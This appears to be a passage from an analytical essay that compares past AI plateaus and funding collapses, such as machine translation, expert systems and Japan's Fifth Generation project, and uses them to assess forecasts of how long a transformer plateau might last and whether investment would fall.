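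Sales followed a different pattern again. A US government study, *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, found that the revenues of companies selling AI products more than doubled between 1988 and 1993. This does not fit well with the usual account of a collapsing market, although the business was unprofitable, dozens of vendors entered and left, and only one had sales of more than $40 million in 1993. The study also reports that military budget cuts had reduced AI research and shifted it away from basic science, so "fell" is still the better entry for research investment.

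### Few funders

Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that early AI was so vulnerable to changes of mind in government because work was concentrated in a few laboratories, those laboratories needed expensive computers and, perhaps most important, the field lacked commercial products that might have attracted other sponsors.

Dependence on a few funders could explain the collapses of machine translation, British AI and the DARPA speech programme that ended in 1976. In machine translation, three agencies had jointly commissioned the report that condemned the field. This explanation does not fit American symbolic AI. According to Haigh, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, yet its funding for the main laboratories barely fell in the years that followed. Japan is a clearer exception, since a single ministry went straight from one ten-year programme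 to the next. Expert systems are an exception of the opposite kind. Many companies paid for them, but those companies shared the same expectations and lost confidence at about the same time.

The National Research Council's figures imply that in 1988 DARPA provided 42 per cent of federal funding for basic AI research and 80 per cent for applied AI research. When DARPA cut its spending on basic research that year, civilian agencies made up the difference. They could hardly have made up a similar cut in applied AI research, because they spent only $10 million on it, compared with DARPA's $151 million.

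A sole funder makes research investment less predictable, but not necessarily lower. A single decision could end most of the support, as it did in Britain, or continue funding after a disappointing project, as it did in Japan.

### Revenue from existing products

Three cases support the idea that existing revenue protects research. IBM's profits kept its speech group going after DARPA withdrew. Chipmakers sold multicore processors while new uses for GPUs emerged. The largest technology companies now pay for much of their AI work with revenue from older businesses.

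But profitable companies also drop research they could afford. IBM employees helped to launch AI in the 1950s, yet the National Research Council reports that an internal IBM document of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for the field. Exxon left speech recognition within three years of hiring the Bakers. Japan's computer makers expected no product soon from the Fifth Generation work and did not continue it, although they could easily have afforded to. *Fifth Generation Computer* puts the work's annual cost at less than 1 per cent of research spending in the electronics and communications equipment industry.

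Revenue from the plateaued technology itself gives research less protection. Product sales at Symbolics, the Lisp machine maker, fell by almost half in two years. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which also began as bold ideas in university and company labs. Database companies such as Oracle prospered, while most buyers of expert systems struggled to develop the skills to use them. Revenue therefore protects research only if customers keep buying during the plateau and the company expects to use the results.

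### A successor that already works

This explanation can easily become circular, because people tend to call a successor "working" once it has won. A fairer test is whether the successor beat the established approach when the plateau became apparent. Deep networks did so in speech by 2011 and in vision in 2012, and both fields switched quickly. Machine translation had no such successor in 1966 and waited about 26 years.

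Other cases fit this pattern badly. Neural translation was still more than two points behind the best conventional system in 2014, but it took over within about two years. According to a National Research Council account based on a 1998 article, James and Janet Baker's statistical approach to speech recognition soon outperformed competing systems in DARPA's programme of the 1970s. It still took about ten years to become dominant, because computers were at first too slow for it to be of much use.

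In Japan, MITI began funding neural networks almost immediately, but the programme did not produce a breakthrough. Money can move without a working successor, so a short succession lag in one agency's budget is weak evidence of progress.

### Hardware, data and skills that carry over

The explanation that fits the most cases is that the change to a new paradigm took less time when more people, data or models carried over from the old one. The perceptron group at SRI learned Lisp and joined symbolic AI in the same building. Speech researchers trained neural networks on recordings that others had collected for statistical methods, and reinforcement learning starts from models that pretraining has already produced. Less carried over at Intel, where experience with CPUs helped little with GPUs, and the change took longer.

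Hardware also held back neural networks. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *the perceptron controversy* argues that earlier success would have required an unaffordable amount of silicon. An ordinary computer reuses a small calculating circuit for each step, whereas a machine built as a neural network needs many circuits working at once. This argument applies less to neural networks simulated on ordinary computers, but such simulations were too slow for large networks.

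The Fifth Generation project is the main exception. MITI switched from it to Real World Computing at once, although most of the technical knowledge did not carry over. The ministry's way of organising research did carry over, and in Treleaven's view the new plan was little more than the old one with "logic" replaced by "neural networks".

Carry-over and an affordable successor best explain how quickly the switches happened. Revenue from outside the plateaued technology better explains whether total investment held up. The table is not enough to separate these causes reliably. Apart from the perceptron and the Fifth Generation, every short lag dates from after 2010, when GPUs, large datasets, shared tests and wealthy companies were all present.

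### What happens to the specialists

A field can prosper while specialists in the old approach do badly. Computer vision had no lull after 2012, but knowledge of how to design features by hand lost much of its value. Specialists can also keep their jobs while the industry around them shrinks, as most established AI professors did after the expert-systems bust.

Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that Peter Hart, who worked on SRI's robot in the 1960s, turned to expert systems when the robot money ran out. Hart then ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger and co-founded an expert-systems company in 1983. Terry Winograd, whose SHRDLU program had been one of AI's great successes, left the field to study software design and how people use computers.

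Companies found it harder to adapt. According to Senator, none of the four best-known specialists in building expert systems survives, although some of their names outlasted the boom by many years. The British firm Logica bought Carnegie Group in 1998, another company bought Inference in 1999, Teknowledge stopped operating between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019.

Japan's specialists are hard to count. Ishikawa gives about 100 young engineers for the Fifth Generation project, well below 황's figure of 184. A 1992 New York Times report, which Watkins reproduces, suggests the project trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of people. This higher figure may include people at the computer makers. It is useful evidence of training but does not show how many later used what they had learned.

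### The cost of changing direction

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. He studied requests for applications, in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets aside grants for topics it has chosen. He used a text-matching program to score how closely each request resembled a scientist's earlier papers, then estimated how that similarity, the money on offer and the expected number of competitors affected the decision to apply.

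Scientists needed about four times as much expected grant money to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces an earlier abstract that puts the difference at $1 million a year. A one-standard-deviation change in subject is small. Myers's appendix gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The extra money would persuade that scientist to work on a vaccine for a monkey virus related to HIV instead of a dengue vaccine, still in rhesus monkeys.

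Similarity also mattered far more than money in the raw data. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The change may not last, since the science-advocacy group ACSH writes in a summary of the working paper that many scientists returned to their main interests when the grant ended.

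These costs are probably higher than in most AI research. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas the Toronto group won the 2012 image contest with two gaming GPUs. NIH staff also told Myers that they use these requests to fill gaps in subjects with no active grants, and scientists may avoid those subjects for good reasons. The scientists in the study could also usually continue their old work. A plateau makes staying less attractive, so it should take less money to persuade people to leave.

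*The pivot penalty in research*, which Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues published in Nature in 2025, examines how well researchers do after they move to a new research area. Hill and colleagues compared the journals cited in each of about 26 million papers with those its authors had cited in earlier work, on a scale from 0 (the same mixture of journals) to 1 (no overlap). They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year.

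Papers closest to their authors' earlier work were hits 7.4 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for those furthest from it. Patents showed a similar penalty, which has grown over recent decades. Scientists who turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic also faced the penalty, so it is less likely that the result merely reflects weaker researchers changing subject more often.

The measure would miss some paradigm changes. A vision researcher who replaced an SVM with a neural network but kept citing the same vision research would hardly appear to have moved. Such researchers kept their problems, data and colleagues, which may explain how Andrew Zisserman's group at Oxford changed methods successfully in two years. Moving from logic programming to neural networks required giving up much more.

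A new approach can still grow quickly if most specialists in the old one never switch, provided someone funds newcomers. Newcomers made up most of the neural network revival of the 1980s. Choosing the new approach penalizes new students far less than specialists, because the students have little earlier work to leave behind.

### Why the rows are weak evidence

The eight cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. DARPA was an important funder in several of them. Japan's Fifth Generation project helped bring about two other government expansions of AI research, DARPA's Strategic Computing programme and Britain's Alvey Programme. John Pierce chaired both the committee that condemned machine translation and the one that opposed DARPA's speech programme. The later switches in vision, speech and translation all drew on the same advances in neural networks and GPUs, and involved some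 of the same researchers. Counting them as three separate confirmations of an explanation would exaggerate the evidence for it.

People also decided many of the dates, and whom to blame, in hindsight. Olazaran argues that the official account of the perceptron's failure arose as symbolic AI researchers established their field and justified their claim to funding. Researchers rewrote that history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. If neural networks had never returned, few people would now regard their decline in the 1960s as an important plateau.

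The succession lag includes only successors that won, which leaves out approaches such as case-based reasoning. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that a 1996 textbook by the philosopher Andy Clark treated artificial life as one of three main approaches to AI, alongside symbolic AI and neural networks. Artificial life was a broad category that included simple robots and programs that evolve. It soon faded as a field, although related work led to robot vacuum cleaners and other products. Someone compiling this table in 1996 might have named artificial life as the successor to expert systems.

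Failed successors can also use up a lot of money. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Cyc received more than $500 million and 400 researchers from an American industrial consortium. That is more money than MITI spent on the whole Fifth Generation project. Cyc has no row in the table because it never took over the field, but its funding was part of the cost of looking for a better approach.

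The choice of cases probably biases the table in both directions. Approaches that faded without a successor have no succession lag, so leaving them out makes replacement look quicker and more certain than it is. Researchers also overcome many small plateaus with ordinary improvements, and historians have no critical report, cancelled programme or bankruptcy to write about. Leaving those plateaus out makes funding collapses look more common than they are.

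## What the cases imply for forecasts of a transformer plateau

The eight cases are too few and too interdependent to give a probability for what would follow a plateau in transformer-based AI. They are more useful for testing the reasoning behind existing forecasts, which range from a pause of a few months to a bust like the one in expert systems.

### A few months of confusion

The blogger Scott Alexander expects the shortest pause. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not necessarily far away even if it needs a new paradigm. AGI usually means AI that can match people at all cognitive work. Alexander is responding to a common argument from some sceptics, who say that language models can never reach that level and conclude that AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away.

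He thinks the leading companies will not risk much on other approaches while larger language models keep improving. If the improvement stops, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try out proposals they already have, after which progress would continue from where language models left off. He answers the objection that good ideas get harder to find by arguing that the number of researchers also grows. He also argues that a new idea need not take years to scale up, since most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building up computing power, which the companies now have.

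Reasoning models are the best precedent for the forecast that a replacement would follow a transformer plateau within months. Rivals copied the first one within six months, but the method already worked when people noticed the slowdown in pretraining. Machine translation researchers also had proposals for new methods in 1966, and the field waited about 26 years because none of them worked. A few months is a reasonable estimate for adopting a method that already works, but far too short for finding one.

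It is unclear which of these situations the companies would be in. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives a roughly 50 per cent chance that AGI still needs "one or two big ideas", according to Transformer. A new approach may also perform worse than the old one at first, as neural translation did. And the reply about scaling up applies better to computing power than to data. World models, for example, still lack most of the video they need.

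### Whether a bust could happen again

Senator compares the present boom with that of expert systems, and hopes for the ending he calls realism, in which language models become one tool among many. In the worse ending, disillusionment, companies shut down pilot projects, research funding disappears and applicants avoid the term "AI" in their proposals. He thinks expert systems ended this way partly because they did only a small part of anyone's job. A program that diagnosed diseases saved doctors little time, since diagnosis takes little of their day. Language models can help with far more of a job, but a company can still find that speeding up one step leaves the whole process as slow as before.

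Senator also notes that manufacturers produced Lisp machines in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories, whereas today's AI chips come from some of the richest companies in the world. Writing shortly after GPT-5's release in August 2025, when scepticism about larger models was common, he considered the third ending, explosion, "not inconceivable". Faster progress in 2026 has made that ending more likely than it looked then.

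Investment could collapse even without a technical plateau. Senator worries that rivalry will push companies to release systems they do not understand, and that a disaster would bring heavy regulation and end funding. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs cost about $500 million in computing power alone, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Companies may cut this investment sharply if it does not bring in enough revenue. That would slow the growth in computing power used for training, which has been about fivefold a year, and progress would depend more on better methods.

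Progress on methods may slow as well, because researchers need computing power to test new ones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines time horizons, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. In its model, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of computing power, so if the growth rate of computing power halves, a time horizon that doubled every six months doubles every twelve. Using OpenAI's projection of its computing power, the paper finds that AI would reach one-month tasks at 80 per cent reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

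That delay is long enough to count as a lull in progress, although spending would still be rising. The model excludes the possibility that AI improves itself through software alone. It also relies on both computing power and time horizons having grown at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, but scores on Epoch AI's broader index began rising faster in 2024.

### Odds of a collapse in investment

In 2023 an AI governance researcher estimated a 5 per cent chance of an AI winter by 2030, defined as a fall of at least half in yearly global AI investment. More than three and a half years have passed without one. If the risk was spread evenly over the period, the chance of one by 2030 is now between 2 and 3 per cent.

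Spending has since grown so much that the definition has lost some of its meaning. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. Half of that would be only about a fifth less than they spent in 2025. Halving the planned spending would badly hurt suppliers and investors but still leave far more money for AI than when the forecast was made.

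Later sources are less precise. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how a fall could happen but gives no odds. In November 2026, a year after surveying the arguments about whether AI is a bubble, Lee and Thompson (2026) still listed the question as open in *The five most important debates in AI right now*.

Total research investment fell after four of the eleven plateaus in the comparison, or 36 per cent. At that rate, a 20 per cent chance of a transformer plateau by 2030 implies a rough chance of 7 per cent that a plateau occurs and investment then falls. The chance of investment falling by half would be lower, since not every fall would be that large. The four plateaus that preceded falls also all began before 1990, when research depended on fewer and poorer sponsors. But a recession or a war over Taiwan's chip factories could cut investment without a plateau. An estimate anywhere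 from 2 to 15 per cent seems defensible on this evidence.

### A long wait without a bust

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait than Alexander does, but for other reasons. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion published on 27 November, his median date for full automation is 2040. He and the other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, disagree mainly about whether AI systems could speed up their own development without more chips or new outside data. In such a loop, each improvement would help the systems find the next, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence for it is too weak. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. He thinks companies will probably automate AI research fully in 2027, and that weaknesses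 such as the need for huge amounts of data will then disappear quickly.

Erdil's date is not a forecast of a plateau, since he expects AI systems to beat any game on the video game store Steam in 2027 and to fold laundry with robots at about human speed. If he is right, research investment could keep growing throughout, because systems far short of full automation would still be worth paying for. The danger lies in investors' expectations, because a company that borrowed on the assumption of full automation by 2028 could fail even during a period of steady progress.

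His expected date has also moved roughly 15 years earlier in less than two years. In 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that automating everything a remote worker does would take about 30 years, though that question is not quite the same as the one in his newer forecast.

### Lessons from earlier forecasts

Early forecasts of human-level AI moved in the opposite direction. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosive increase in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. Muehlhauser dates the peak of such hopes to between 1956 and 1973 but finds that later writers exaggerate them. In 1970, for example, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

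Recent forecasts have mostly moved to earlier dates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the median date in a survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that AI forecasts are always too optimistic. The historical record also provides less evidence than it appears to, because about 70 per cent of the 65 individual predictions Muehlhauser examined came from three groups of people, two of them closely linked.

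Muehlhauser concludes that enthusiasm during the AI boom of the early 1980s was much more about narrow commercial products than human-level AI. The bust followed when those products disappointed their buyers. Customers' disappointment with AI products may therefore be a better warning sign of a fall in investment than researchers' loss of belief in AGI.

Sound criticism of a paradigm is also not enough to predict when its funding will fall. Muehlhauser judges that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was largely right in 1965 about the limits of symbolic AI, and for roughly the right reasons, but American funding for the main laboratories held up for years afterwards.

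### Waiting by the calendar

Alexander estimates the wait for a new paradigm with the Lindy effect, the tendency of some things to last longer the longer they have already lasted. If a paradigm is T years old, the chance of waiting more than t further years for the next one is

T/(T + t).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The chance of waiting more than nine further years for a new paradigm is 9/18, so the median wait is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three is 9/12, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of a new paradigm within three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, and there is a 25 per cent chance of one within about five.

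Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains how such a rule can arise. Suppose a successor is equally likely to appear in any year, but nobody knows how likely. At a rate k, the chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−kt). If every rate from 0 to some maximum K is equally plausible, the average of these chances is

(1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt),

which is close to 1/(Kt) once Kt is large. Dividing the value for T + t years by the value for T years gives T/(T + t). The paradigm itself does not become any harder to replace. Nine years without a successor are simply evidence against the higher rates.

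### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which 100,000 people work on AI should count for more than a year in which 10,000 do. Suppose research effort grew at a continuous rate of 20 per cent a year for nine years. Measured in years of work at today's level, the total is

(1 − e^(−0.2 × 9))/0.2 = 4.2.

If each unit of effort has the same unknown chance of producing a successor, the median further effort needed equals the effort already spent. That takes 3.0 years if effort keeps growing, 4.2 if it stays flat and 8.3 if it halves at once. The chance of a successor within five years is 67 per cent if effort keeps growing and 37 per cent if it halves. A deep fall in investment following a plateau therefore makes the plateau last longer.

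*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) developed a more careful version of this method to forecast AGI. It started with Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success at the next attempt at 1/(n + 2) after n failures. Treating each year since 1956 as a failed attempt gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given a 91 per cent chance of success in the first ten years, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project.

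Davidson therefore chose a much lower chance for the first attempt, based on how long comparable technologies took. With 1 in 300 for the first year, the chance by 2036 falls to 4 per cent. It rises to 8 per cent when he counts researchers' work instead of years, because the number of AI researchers was growing unusually fast. He calls the results "semi-informative priors", meaning starting estimates based on a little general knowledge, to be adjusted for other evidence. He deliberately left out how capable AI already was, so his 2021 numbers are not a current forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes them as useful mainly for checking detailed models, which may all share the same mistakes.

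Davidson's preferred unit makes the investment response even more important. He assumes that each 1 per cent rise in the total research ever done has the same chance of success, which allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If effort has grown 20 per cent a year since long before 2017, the total equals five years of work at today's level and has grown about sixfold in nine years. The median successor then needs another sixfold rise, or about 25 more years of work at today's level. The table gives the median wait in years for each way of counting:

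| Equal chance of success for each | Growth continues | Effort stays flat | Effort halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Unit of effort | 3.0 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| 1 per cent rise in total effort | 9 | 25 | 50 |

The last row shows a weakness in Alexander's case. He says that growing numbers of researchers make up for harder problems, so advances keep arriving at a fairly steady pace. The median wait is nine years under that assumption, but only while the growth continues. If a plateau merely stopped research effort from growing, the wait would be almost three times as long.

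The effort that goes into finding a successor matters most, however. The five start-ups with the best-known alternatives have raised little more than 1 per cent of what companies invested in AI in 2024. If total investment halved while the share for alternatives rose from 1 per cent to 4, funding for alternatives would double. If the wait for a successor shortens in proportion to that funding, the median would fall from 4.2 years to 2.1. A bust after a plateau could therefore bring a successor sooner, provided that enough of the remaining money moved to alternatives.

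### How far to trust the rule

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves criticized a similar rule, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had used to predict how long the Berlin Wall would stand. Caves objected that Gott ignored everything people know about a thing besides its age. The rule gives a woman on her 50th birthday a one in three chance of living past 150, which is wrong because people already know how long humans live.

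Nobody has comparable knowledge of how long paradigms last. The succession lags in the eight cases run from almost nothing to about 26 years, so they barely narrow the possibilities. The rule is therefore less misleading for AI than for birthdays, but even a little prior knowledge changes the result. If someone had given a successor a one in ten chance of appearing in the transformer's first year, Davidson's method would now put the median wait at 18 years instead of nine.

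The choice of start date affects the forecast just as much. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes reasoning models in 2024. If those count as a new paradigm, T is two years and the median wait is also two years.

The choice of what to count can also produce absurd forecasts. The computing power used for training has grown about fivefold a year. If each unit were equally likely to yield a successor to the transformer, and growth continued at that rate, the median wait would be about five months. The same calculation would have given the same answer in 2020, 2022 and 2024.

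Ord shows that the Lindy effect disappears when the yearly chance of an ending grows exponentially. This happens if effort grows exponentially and each unit of effort is equally likely to end the paradigm. At 20 per cent growth, the median wait never exceeds 3.5 years, however old the paradigm becomes. The rule for calendar years and the rule for units of effort therefore rest on incompatible assumptions, and the historical record is too short to show which is right.

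Both rules also treat the present as an ordinary moment, but a plateau would make companies search much harder for alternatives, which should shorten the wait for a successor. However, the rules estimate when a successor appears, and the succession lag lasts until that successor dominates. For example, back-propagation became widely known in 1986, but deep learning did not dominate AI until almost 30 years later.

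### What is different now

Several of today's conditions make a long lull less likely than in the 1970s or 1980s. The biggest companies can fund research with income from their other businesses. Customers already use language models and could keep using them even if the next model were no better. But a plateau could slowly reduce the income from these models, because cheaper rivals would catch up with the leading ones and prices would fall, leaving less profit to spend on research.

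Debt makes a sharper fall in research investment more likely. A company that builds a data centre from its profits can wait for the returns, but one that borrowed has to keep paying its lenders and might have to cut research even if its managers still believed in it. Investors also tend to share the same expectations, as the buyers of expert systems did, so having many of them protects research funding less than one might expect.

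Existing data centres would soften a fall in research funding. Their chips are good at the multiplications that almost every kind of neural network needs, so most of the proposed successors to the transformer could use them immediately. If demand for the chips fell, owners would probably rent them out cheaply, and half of today's research budget could buy more than half of today's computing power. This would help for only a few years, since chips age, and would help little if the successor needed a different kind of hardware.

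### Whether a plateau would stall AI-assisted research

AI systems that do research are the biggest difference from every earlier case, and the hardest to judge. In September 2026 three AI researchers discussed the subject in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. All three found it plausible that AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years, according to 张's Chinese news report on the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远*. If effort of every kind became ten times as productive and then stayed flat, the median wait of 4.2 years would shrink to five months. The actual gain would be smaller, because experiments would still need computing power and time.

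Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the AI company Baseten, described how AI progress and AI-assisted research could stall together if further improvement requires fundamentally new methods that current systems cannot invent. Moore's law looked smooth but depended on many separate inventions, and AI progress may too. O'Neill distinguishes research with a clear target, which machines can optimise, from open-ended science, where someone first has to choose the target. His example of choosing a target is the decision to train a model to predict text when DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games. He sees that decision as a leap of human intuition, and nobody knows whether AI can make similar ones.

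Even so, a plateau would leave researchers with the AI tools they already had. The tools would stop improving, which would end any acceleration, but researchers would still work faster than they did without them.

The earlier cases also suggest that progress often depended less on new inventions than on data, faster computers and people willing to test existing methods on a large scale. Neural networks were decades old when they became the dominant approach in vision and speech, and mathematicians had developed hidden Markov models before speech researchers gave up on hand-written knowledge. Even AI systems that could only write code and run experiments would speed up much of that testing. They would help least if progress depended on an idea that nobody had yet made work, as in perceptron research in the 1960s.
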